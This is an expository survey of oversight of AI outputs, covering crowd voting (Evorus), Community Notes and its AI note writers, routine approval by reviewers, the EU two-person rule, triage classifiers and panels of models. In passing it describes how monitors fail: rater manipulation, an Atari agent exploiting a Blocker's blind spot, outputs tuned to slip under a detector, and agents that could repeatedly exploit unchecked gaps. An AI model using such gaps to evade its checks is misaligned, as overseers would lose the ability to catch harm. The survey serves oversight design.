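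Eighty users held 281 conversations with Evorus in three phases. In the first phase (113 conversations), the system picked one of four chatbots at random every half minute to propose a reply, which needed one human vote. In the second (129 conversations), only workers replied, for comparison. In the third (39 conversations), half the conversations had automation, and a chatbot's reply needed two human votes.

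One of the bots, Filler Bot, ignored the conversation and chose at random from 13 stock phrases, such as "Thanks" and "Is there anything else I can help you with?" When one vote was required, it did better than the three bots that tried to respond to the user.

| Who proposed the reply | Share accepted in the first phase |
|---|---|
| Human workers | 72.04% |
| Filler Bot (random stock phrases) | 41.67% |
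| Interview Bot (answers from television interviews) | 33.33% |
| Chorus Bot (answers from earlier Chorus conversations) | 30.99% |
| Cleverbot (a commercial chatbot) | 30.99% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that people often found commonplace replies acceptable. Such replies are rarely wrong but also rarely helpful. A panel that judges only whether a reply is acceptable could likewise favour an AI system that avoids saying anything definite, which would make the system safer but less useful.

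When two votes were required, Chorus Bot had the highest acceptance rate of the four. The second vote may have helped, since two people are less likely than one to casually approve an empty phrase. But at the same time, the researchers had the system request bot replies six times as often and begin to learn which bot suited which message. With so few conversations, it is impossible to separate the effect of the second vote from the effects of these other changes.

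The voting program hardly learned to reject messages. Huang and colleagues trained it on 1,682 messages that Chorus workers had approved and 674 that they had voted down. In tests on held-out messages, it approved 98.2% of those the workers had approved but rejected only 13.4% of those they had voted down. When it recommended approval, it was right 74.0% of the time. A program that approved everything would have been right 71.4% of the time, the share of approved messages in the data.

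Huang and colleagues think the program may have had too few downvotes to learn from, since Chorus had encouraged upvotes. Pay also favored upvotes, because a worker earned 100 points for an upvote and another 500 if the message was sent. The program's three most useful clues all concerned the past performance of the worker who had written the message, so its votes depended partly on the author. Relying on an author's record would be little help against an AI system that is usually reliable and occasionally dangerous.

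The researchers therefore let the program vote only to approve, and only when it was fairly confident. In the first phase, at least one human also had to vote. Human votes per message fell by 13.8% compared with the phase without automation, and the cost per message fell by 32.8%, from 21.1 to 14.2 cents.

Huang and colleagues conclude that automation did not make conversations worse. Outside raters used five-point scales to score 54 conversations with bot replies and 46 without. Satisfaction was slightly higher with bots (3.57 compared with 3.47), but clarity (3.74 compared with 4.04) and responsiveness (3.52 compared with 3.88) were lower. The samples were small, so these figures don't rule out a modest loss of quality. Bad replies occasionally got through. A user who asked about the new iPhone got the reply "There is no iPhone 7", and a worker later said that some automatic replies made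 no sense.

The bots in Evorus proposed weather reports, restaurant tips and small talk, and the workers chose what would help the user. Nobody tested whether the workers would catch a harmful answer that looked helpful. The experiment shows that a small crowd can keep a conversation with software going, and that the result depends heavily on how many votes a reply needs.

### How Community Notes counts ratings

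On X, volunteers write notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". A note appears under the post for everyone only if the rating algorithm gives it helpful status. The post stays up, so the note works as a public label.

The algorithm looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give its basic model. If a "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the algorithm predicts the rating that person u gives to note n as

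r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to give good ratings, iᵤ is how generous this person is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term measures whether the person and the note lean the same way. Raters don't have to state their politics, because the algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings by finding the values that best reproduce them. Under the basic rule, it publishes a note if iₙ is above 0.4 and fₙ, the note's lean, is between −0.5 and 0.5.

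Suppose there are two camps of raters, with f at 0.8 and −0.8, and that μ and iᵤ add up to 0.2 for everyone. If both camps rate a note 1, the only values that fit are iₙ = 0.8 and fₙ = 0, so the note appears. If the first camp rates it 1 and the second rates it 0, the values are iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 0.625, and the note fails both tests. It still fails if the first camp is three times as large, although 75% of raters called it helpful. (The real algorithm has to estimate everything at once from incomplete ratings, so its fit is less exact.)

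This rule would have helped Periscope's juries, where a partisan audience could silence a dissenter by majority vote. It can't help when both camps make the same mistake. For example, people who disagree about immigration may all overlook the same error in a computer program. The rule also needs a record of each person's past ratings, which newcomers lack.

### AI note writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes alongside people, while human raters still decide which notes to show. According to the paper, people would probably remain better at covering breaking news and niche subjects, and at noticing topics the AI writers overlooked.

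X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Anyone can build an AI writer, but it must first pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. For example, at least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must be free of abuse. Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 later published notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active when the researchers counted.

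After that, ratings determine how much each AI writer may submit. Its score is

(helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes,

where "all notes" includes those still undecided. A writer with a score of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. If at least eight of its last ten decided notes were unhelpful, it may submit only two. People have no such quota based on ratings, although on average they would score poorly. Among human notes with enough ratings to judge, 10.4% were helpful and 9.0% unhelpful. Raters see a label on AI-written notes, so they know what they are judging.

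This quota could be useful for other AI systems. A panel's verdicts usually affect one output at a time, but with the quota, a run of negative verdicts also reduces how much the system can produce and how much reviewers have to check.

By June 2026, X's own AI writer was producing a large part of Community Notes. Miller and colleagues measured these shares over four weeks:

| Measure | X's own AI writer |
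|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Ratings received | 22% |
| Notes rated helpful | 52% |
| Views of helpful notes | 55% |

It used so few ratings partly because software withdrew notes that were likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues also report that the number of helpful notes a day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. They credit the AI writers with contributing to the rise, but they had no comparison group to show what would have happened without the AI writers.

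Other studies disagree about whether AI notes are more likely than human ones to reach helpful status. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that 14.1% of AI notes did so, compared with 9.0% of human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer and found the reverse, with 13.1% of its notes and 18.0% of human notes reaching that status. Their AI writer was at a disadvantage because it submitted notes later and so collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. It still had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers. Miller and colleagues add that, once Li and Bakker adjusted for differences in exposure to raters, the AI's notes were of higher quality than the human average.

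Having people and AI write notes together has worked less well so far. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* also covers collaborative notes, which an AI revises in response to people's suggestions. Only 1.8% of these notes reached helpful status. Many had too few ratings to qualify, since a note generally needs at least ten and the median collaborative note had five raters. About three quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other notes.

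None of these success rates measures whether the notes were true. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but that was before X allowed AI writers. X has trained its AI writer on data about which notes people found helpful. This should make the notes clearer and better sourced, but it could also teach the AI to sound convincing to raters when it is wrong. The ratings alone couldn't reveal that, so someone would have to check a sample of published notes thoroughly.

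### Hours to reach a verdict

Community Notes is far too slow to veto anything in real time. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours for notes published up to January 2025. More recently, Li and Bakker found that human-written notes that were rated helpful took a median of 5.9 hours, and that their AI writer's notes took longer.

AI can shorten the writing stage. Among posts that received notes from both X's AI writer and someone else, the AI's note came first 60% of the time. But X offers posts to AI writers only after users have signalled that something may be wrong, for example by requesting a note. The median post was three hours old when it entered the largest of the four lists that AI writers work from, and ten hours old when it entered the smallest.

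Ratings are also scarce. Among notes that never got a verdict, 54% had fewer than ten ratings. More AI-written notes can't fix this shortage, and without limits they would make it worse, because the same volunteers would have more notes to rate. When AI text needs approval, a shortage of raters at least keeps unapproved text from being published, but here it also leaves the misleading post uncorrected.

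### Biased and dishonest raters

Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were truly helpful. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes and neither group was polarised, the algorithm worked well. It left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished, and 7.0% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

Real volunteers rate only a small fraction of notes. When the simulation copied this pattern, with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, more than 40% of helpful notes went unpublished under every set of assumptions. That share rose above 80% when raters differed greatly in how generous they were. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those the algorithm published were unhelpful. The algorithm did best when people tended to rate notes from the other camp.

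The researchers then added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. When about 12% of raters always did this, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. These raters didn't need to coordinate, but the researchers estimate that a coordinated group of between 5 and 20% of raters can suppress notes of its choice.

The algorithm has a filter that removes people whose ratings often differ from the final verdicts. It caught most of the dishonest raters while they were rare. Once they reached about 12%, they had changed the verdicts enough that they no longer stood out. Any system that scores reviewers by their agreement with the group has the same weakness.

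By comparison, a majority vote among reviewers who are right 80% of the time can withstand up to 37.5% of the pool voting in bad faith, if the panel is large enough. The two figures come from very different models, but a rule that demands agreement across camps should generally have the lower one, because it lets a minority block something more easily, even as it makes it harder for one camp to push something through.

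Whether that is a weakness depends on what the crowd is voting on. For notes, blocking is the main danger, because a blocked note leaves a falsehood uncorrected. For an AI agent that wants to delete files, wrongly blocking a step usually does less harm than wrongly allowing it. In the simulations, dishonest raters hardly changed the share of unhelpful notes that got published. But they were trying only to suppress good notes, so we can infer little from this about raters who want to get bad notes approved.

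### When approval becomes routine

In Evorus and Community Notes, nothing reaches the public until people approve it. Some researchers would hesitate to call this oversight. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a required approval to a gate and a chance to veto to a switch. A system with a gate produces nothing until a person acts, which makes that person part of how it decides, while a system with a switch runs by itself unless someone outside the process steps in. They count a compulsory sign-off as a gate "however routine" it becomes. Periscope's juries had a switch, since comments appeared without their consent.

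Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) go further in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, writing that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". If a reviewer clicks "approve" on every step of an agent's work, the agent does what it would have done without the reviewer, only later. If a step goes wrong, the company can then say that a person approved it.

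The argument is convincing about routine approval, but it doesn't apply to every gate. A panel that stops 94% of harmful outputs protects users whether its members work at a gate or a switch. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which seems the more useful test. They also warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The practical question is how quickly people who approve outputs all day stop checking them.

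Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise AI agents that write code. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. They did much more checking afterwards, but they took shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and reviewed the plan instead of the code.
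- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

The number of things a person approves is a poor guide to how well they reviewed them, as two of the developers show. One, who worked on large systems and had to be able to explain the code to colleagues, said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another, who had released a feature in a programming language learned within the past month, had also reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". The first developer could probably have spotted a subtle mistake that the second didn't know the language well enough to notice.

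Developers also have a reason to put off objecting. An agent may change other parts of the program when it fixes a problem, so developers have to review everything again. One said that redirecting an agent mid-task didn't work and that it was better to stop it and start over. A tired reviewer may decide that a problem is less serious if a veto means repeating an hour's work.

Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked for the same company as the researchers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. Interviews also can't show how many mistakes they missed. But the interviewees understood the technology and had to answer for the results, while paid strangers on a panel would understand it less and be less accountable.

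Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who reviewed a chatbot's conversations with 159 statistics students over three months. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They read the conversations afterwards, so their comments labelled the chatbot's replies without delaying them. The tutors called the work "tiring", "boring" and "tedious". The researchers say nobody could have properly reviewed the chatbot's 2,493 interactions with students as they happened.

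The tutors' judgements were also inconsistent. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Several said that nobody had told them clearly how the chatbot was supposed to behave. Faas and colleagues argue that a better screen layout can't fix this, because someone has to decide on the standard and take responsibility for it. A panel therefore needs a settled standard before anyone votes.

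The tutors also wanted to know whether their comments made any difference. The researchers used the comments to change the chatbot only once, in the ninth week. Afterwards the tutors understood the purpose of the work better but were still unsure about their influence. They also liked choosing which conversations to review and sharing interesting ones with each other. Sharing may keep people interested, but members of a voting panel should not share conversations until everyone has voted.

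### Making approval rare and informed

One reply to the objection is to ask for approval less often and give people what they need to judge. Suppose an agent's task has 40 steps and two of them can't be undone. A reviewer with ten minutes has 15 seconds per step to approve all 40, but five minutes per step to approve only those two. That is enough time to read the instructions, look at the files and ask what the agent is trying to do.

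None of these studies tested whether this works, but the developers' habits give it some support. Several preferred to put effort into limits and plans at the start, and one kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Such limits work even when no one is paying attention at the right moment, and they leave fewer decisions to make.

Reviewing may still become routine even when requests are rare. If only one in 1,000 irreversible steps is harmful, a reviewer who sees two a day will approve nearly all of them for years. People tend to miss rare targets even when they have plenty of time, so allowing five minutes for each step would not necessarily keep the reviewer alert.

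A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because a careful reviewer also approves nearly everything when nearly everything is harmless. Harmful test steps can help distinguish careful reviewers from inattentive ones, as long as the agent can't carry out those steps.

### A legal requirement for two people

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and its fifth paragraph in effect requires a small panel for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Whoever uses such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

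In Baum and Laux's terms this is a gate, but it applies fairly rarely, only when the system has identified someone and the user wants to act on the match. The people who confirm the match must be qualified to do so. Both must agree, which suits a case where a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person. If two reviewers judge independently and each has a 20% chance of accepting a false match, both accept it only 4% of the time. But if each recognises 80% of true matches, together they confirm only 64% of them.

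The benefit depends on the two people judging separately, and it disappears if the second simply follows the first. Even two people who never speak may both be swayed by the system's suggestion. If they share an impression 30% of the time and otherwise judge independently, they accept 8.8% of false matches, more than twice as many as if they always judged independently.

The rule has a large exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where it doesn't apply if the requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the uses in which a mistake could do the most harm.

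As passed in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the two-person rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the start date depends on whether that amendment is adopted.

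## Letting software choose what people review

Having five people check every output of a large AI service would take thousands of reviewers, and most of them would spend their shifts reading harmless material. *Triage* reduces this work by using cheap software to decide which outputs get a closer and costlier look, either from people or from a slower program. It handles one piece of output at a time, such as a sentence or a few frames of video:

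1. The cheap software scores the piece for how suspicious it looks.
2. If the score is below a threshold, the system releases the piece at once.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the system holds the piece and sends it for the costly check.
4. If the check clears the piece, the system releases it and moves on. If not, the system stops the output.

A false alarm from the cheap software leads to only one check and a short wait, so the operator can set the threshold much lower than if the score alone stopped the output.

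Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, tested triage on AI-generated video. They measured exposure for a single viewer as the number of harmful frames the viewer sees before the system acts:

E = Σ hₜ, added up for every t from ν to min(τ − 1, N).

The video arrives in N chunks, and chunk t contains hₜ harmful frames. The first harmful chunk is ν, and the system stops the stream at chunk τ (τ = N + 1 if it never does). Suppose each chunk has 12 frames and every frame is harmful from the third chunk on. If the system withholds the fifth chunk and everything after it, each viewer sees 24 harmful frames, or 1.5 seconds at 16 frames a second. With 2,000 viewers, that makes 3,000 viewer-seconds of exposure. If the system withholds everything from the third chunk on, exposure is zero.

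### A test on generated video

The video generator in the study turns a written request into a clip of 81 frames, about five seconds long, and shows it in seven chunks. A small program computes the quick score from numbers the generator produces for each chunk before they become a picture, which takes about two thousandths of a second. The slower check uses an AI model that can interpret video to analyze the chunk as a clip, which takes about a third of a second.

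The researchers compared several defences on 374 streams made from unsafe requests and 225 made from harmless ones. The table gives the average exposure for the unsafe requests and the negative effect of each defence on the harmless ones.

| Defence | Harmful frames seen, out of 81 | Frames checked per harmless stream | Harmless streams stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Video model on random chunks | 37.20 | 4.8 | 0.9% |
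| Image classifier on every frame | 9.36 | 80.3 | 1.3% |
| Triage with an image classifier | 8.26 | 5.1 | 1.3% |
| Cheap score alone | 6.61 | 0 | 4.4% |
| Triage with the video model | 2.35 | 5.3 | 0.4% |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 | 1.8% |

Triage with the video model removed about 95% of the exposure while checking one-fifteenth as many harmless frames as the model did when it watched everything. Most of this reduction came from choosing the right chunks, since the same budget used on random chunks left viewers with 37.20 harmful frames. When triage checked about 40 frames per harmless stream, half as many as the full check, it matched the full check at 0.91.

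Triage reduced checking less on streams from unsafe requests, where it checked 21.7 frames compared with 32.6 for the full check. Total checking time per stream fell from 1.85 seconds to 0.56, so the figure of "a fifteenth" applies to a service whose users mostly make harmless requests.

Cao and colleagues set the threshold by running harmless test streams and noting the highest score in each. With n test streams and a limit of α on the share of harmless streams that trigger a check, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of those scores, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 112 test streams and a limit of 10%, it is the 102nd smallest. In the study, 8.8% of new harmless streams then triggered a check. With a limit of 1%, 3.5% did, which can happen with so few test streams. The method controls how often harmless streams trigger checks, but does not limit how much harm gets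 through.

These results also depend on the kind of request. Every unsafe request in the main test named the harmful content, and a filter that read only the requests reduced exposure to zero. In another 509 streams, the requests did not name any harm, but the generator sometimes produced it anyway. Viewers saw an average of 7.91 harmful frames with no defence and 3.26 with triage. An image classifier that looked at two frames a second lowered the average to 2.08, but it checked about twice as many harmless frames as triage did.

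Triage also did badly when the request changed from harmless to unsafe partway through a stream. It left 6.63 harmful frames, compared with 1.48 when the video model checked every chunk. The video model could still detect the harm, but the lightweight score often failed to flag the right chunks for it to check.

### What the human reviewers did

People did not moderate any of these streams. An automatic measure determined which frames counted as harmful, and 50 people later checked its accuracy. Their review was necessary partly because the measure relied on several classifiers and on the same video model that performed the resource-intensive check, which could have made the model look better than it was.

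The 50 participants judged 790 recorded chunks, each shown as six still frames in one image. At least three people labeled each chunk as safe, arguable or harmful, and the chunk received the majority label. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.864. Reviewers of chatbot replies have reached only 0.49 to 0.61 on whether a reply gave unsafe help, so people probably agree more easily about pornography and gore than about advice.

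If arguable chunks count as harmful, people agreed with 96.1% of the automatic measure's flags, and the measure caught 82.8% of the chunks that people would have flagged. The participants had also judged every chunk of 70 complete streams, so the researchers could recalculate exposure from human verdicts alone. Exposure was 48.6 frames with no defence, 39.1 with random checks, 3.1 with triage and 1.2 with the video model run on every chunk. The ranking of the defences therefore doesn't depend on the automatic measure.

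The audit supports the measurements, but doesn't show that a panel could replace the video model during a live stream. At a setting close to the one in the table, about 13% of harmless streams triggered a check, and those streams needed nearly three checks each. If a panel took 12 seconds per check, most viewers would notice no delay, but about one in eight would wait more than half a minute for a five-second clip. A panel is better suited to triage when people are willing to wait for the output, such as an agent's request to delete files.

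### Checking text as it appears

Automatic checks of this kind have existed longer for text. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and a *streaming classifier* rechecks the text as tokens arrive. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes one that checks every token and flags a response when it rates two tokens in a row as unsafe.

To train it, the Qwen team needed to know where each harmful response became harmful. They cut the response off after each token and had several models complete the rest. They marked a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the completions were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text up to that token unsafe.

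Researchers usually grade these classifiers by *F1*, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). On English responses, the largest streaming version averaged 81.1 out of 100, and a version that waits for the whole response averaged 83.9. For each test set, the team used whichever of two strictness settings scored higher.

The streaming version timed its flags fairly well. In about 86% of 813 responses, its first flag fell within the sentence that people had marked as the start of the harm. When the text included the model's reasoning before its answer, the classifier detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. The team had already discarded responses on which the human annotators disagreed, so the remaining examples were probably clearer.

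Newer classifiers read the internal state of the model generating the text, which avoids running a second large model. *PGuard* (2026), also from Alibaba, reports an average F1 of up to 0.860 on responses, compared with 0.830 for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. Of the unsafe responses it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. It slowed the output of a large model by at most 2.3%.

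*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each token before the user sees it. The check added 2.33 milliseconds per token, so a response of 1,024 tokens took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3. A person would need about three minutes to read that much text. ADTGuard's classifier had a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard's streaming version on four of five test sets.

A streaming classifier is fast but less accurate, because it has to judge unfinished text. A sentence that begins with how a poison works, for example, may end with the antidote. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two kinds of error to judging incomplete text, which are blocking harmless answers on sensitive subjects and missing harm when a user has disguised the request. *SentGuard* (2026) instead checks whole sentences and releases only those that pass, so the user waits slightly longer for each one.

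Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm, as they do when panels judge every segment of a video. The training labels strongly affect both false alarms and misses. When Wei and colleagues labelled every token of a harmful response as harmful, including its innocent opening, their classifier made 137 false alarms and missed 10 harmful responses on one test set. When they gradually refined the labels to show where the harm began, it made 38 false alarms and missed 31 harmful responses. The second version is better overall, but an operator who cares only about misses would prefer the first.

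*PGuard* falsely flagged about 2.5% of responses in ordinary traffic. Suppose a classifier does the same and catches 86% of harmful outputs, and one output in 1,000 is harmful. Only about 3% of its flags are then correct, which is far too few for it to veto outputs alone. But it can work well in front of a panel of five whose members are each right 80% of the time:

| | Panel checks everything | Panel checks flagged outputs |
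|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs the panel sees | 100% | 2.6% |
| Reviewers needed for 100 outputs a second | 5,000 | about 130 |
| Harmful outputs stopped | 94% | 81% |
| Vetoes that are correct | 1.6% | 36% |

These figures assume that outputs that fool the classifier are no harder for people to judge than other outputs. The number of reviewers needed also depends on what users ask for. Depending on the version, *PGuard* flagged 0.14 to 0.24% of harmless responses to simple instructions, but 4.4 to 5.4% in a collection of real chatbot conversations.

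*PGuard* also tested triage with a slower AI model as the second check. On simple instructions, the first classifier flagged 0.215% of responses, and the second check reduced the share blocked to 0.056%. On attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, the second check raised the average score from 95.16 to 96.72. The second check received only the responses that the first had flagged, so all of this gain came from removing false alarms.

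### A blocker trained on one person's vetoes

An operator can also train the software on people's vetoes until it can take over the reviewing. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this with AI agents learning to play three Atari games. A person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person blocked the move and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it supervised the agent from then on.

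In Pong, a catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. With blocking, the agent caused no catastrophes in either game and still learned to play well. Without blocking, it received large penalties for catastrophes but never stopped causing them. In Pong, it kept forgetting the penalties and had to relearn them. The veto therefore had to stay in place even after the agent seemed to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

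The third game, Road Runner, was harder because an agent can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. Losing a life on that level was the catastrophe to be prevented. An early Blocker worked until the agent found a spot at the top of the screen where it could die because the Blocker didn't detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 human labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of its previous level. The final rate was one death in 10,000 frames, compared with one in 200 without oversight.

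Cao and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to repair harmful video instead of stopping it. They pushed the generator's internal state away from whatever raised the low-compute score. The score fell below the alarm threshold in 88% of cases, but the average number of harmful frames shown fell only from 46.25 to 40.74. Most of the harm was still on screen, but the software could no longer detect it. Any process that adjusts outputs until they pass a check may produce harmful outputs that the check misses, even when nobody intends this.

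Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time a person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. In Pong, this came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. If ρ had been that high from the start, the person would have had to watch for about 110 days.

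The same formula shows that training software on a panel's verdicts takes many hours of review when harm is rare. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer takes ten seconds over each output and the software needs 120 harmful examples, one reviewer must work for 333 hours and a panel of five for nearly 1,700 hours between them. Pong's catastrophe was also unusually simple, so 120 examples would rarely be enough. Evorus's voting program had 674 rejected messages to learn from and still rejected few bad ones.

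Later work has tried to reduce the labour. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) adds demonstrations, in which a person shows the agent how to do the task. It says the 2017 method trained agents without a single catastrophe, but this was true in only two of the three games. In robotics, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), people generally still watch the robot, decide when to step in and make the correction. The paper gives all three jobs to a second AI agent that learns alongside the robot, and keeps a person as a backstop.

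Saunders and colleagues suggested letting software decide when a person needs to watch, but warned that the software must then have no false negatives. For any new kind of catastrophe, it must either block the action itself or call the person. It could do this by blocking anything unfamiliar until someone has looked at it. That could work for an agent that can wait, but a chatbot receives unfamiliar requests all day.

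### Panels of models

If people are too slow for the resource-intensive check, an operator could have several AI models vote instead. The models can work in parallel, so the vote takes only as long as the slowest one. Shared mistakes limit what a vote can correct, so the main question is how often the models make them.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On a harder set, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Replacing every model on a panel with a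 better one may therefore reduce the number of mistakes while making the remaining ones more alike.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote could not show which one.

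A veto has only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong always agree. For vetoes, it matters more whether models fail on the same items, and estimates of this vary widely:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.21 among ten models judging other models' answers, which made them worth 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors.
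- Kohli found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among three models forecasting events, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

Five models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes, while five people with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 are equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.6. The comparison is rough because forecasting errors differ from wrong verdicts on harmful content, and people who see the same misleading summary in the same 15 seconds may make more similar mistakes than forecasters do.

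Models have a further disadvantage when they review other models' work. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A person is less likely to make the same mistakes as the AI system that wrote the output.

A cheaper arrangement is to let models vote on everything and call people only when the models disagree. This would help with doubtful cases, but people would see none of Kohli's 51 items, because the models were unanimous about them. One good model may be nearly as useful as five for deciding what people should see, and the money saved could pay for more human reviewers.

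### Outputs nobody reviews

When software chooses which outputs people review, they never see the harmful ones it fails to flag. Their vetoes can show how many of its flags were false, but not how many harmful outputs it missed. A panel could agree with every flag even if the software missed most of the harmful outputs.

To find out what the software misses, the operator has to show people a random sample of the unflagged outputs. When Cao and colleagues checked their automatic measure, they included 150 randomly chosen chunks that it had passed. Without these and the 70 complete streams, they could have calculated its precision but not its recall. A small sample was enough because harm was common. Their results imply that people would have called about one in eight of the unflagged chunks harmful or arguable.

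In ordinary use, harm is much rarer and the sample has to be much larger. If the software has caught c harmful outputs and passed U outputs, of which a share m are harmful, its recall is

c / (c + m × U).

Suppose the software flags 10,000 of a million outputs, and 900 of those turn out to be harmful. People then check 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged outputs and find none harmful. A sample of n outputs with no harmful ones shows with 95% confidence only that the harmful share of unflagged outputs is below about 3/n, which here is 0.3%. The software could therefore have missed as many as 2,970 harmful outputs, and its recall could be as low as 23%. To show that recall is at least 90%, people would have to check about 30,000 unflagged outputs and find none harmful, which would take one reviewer about 83 hours at ten seconds per output.

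The operator can save some of this work by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as just below the threshold. If people check one in ten of those outputs and one in 1,000 of the rest, each harmful output they find near the threshold stands for 10, and each one elsewhere stands for 1,000. Cao and colleagues weighted their sample in a similar way. The operator still has to sample low-scoring outputs, because the software may give an unfamiliar kind of failure a very low score.

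Random checks also make it harder to exploit a blind spot repeatedly. If people review 1% of unflagged outputs, a single harmful one has a 99% chance of escaping review, but if an agent or user exploits the same gap 300 times, reviewers have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. This works best when nobody can predict which outputs people will check.

People can review and label most sampled outputs after release, so users don't have to wait. Sampling therefore usually can't prevent the harm it finds, but the operator can use the labels to decide what to add to the software's training and to the reviewers' test items.

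People tend to miss rare targets, so the operator will also underestimate how many harmful outputs the software passed. Mixing the sample with flagged outputs and known test items, without marking which is which, would help correct for this.
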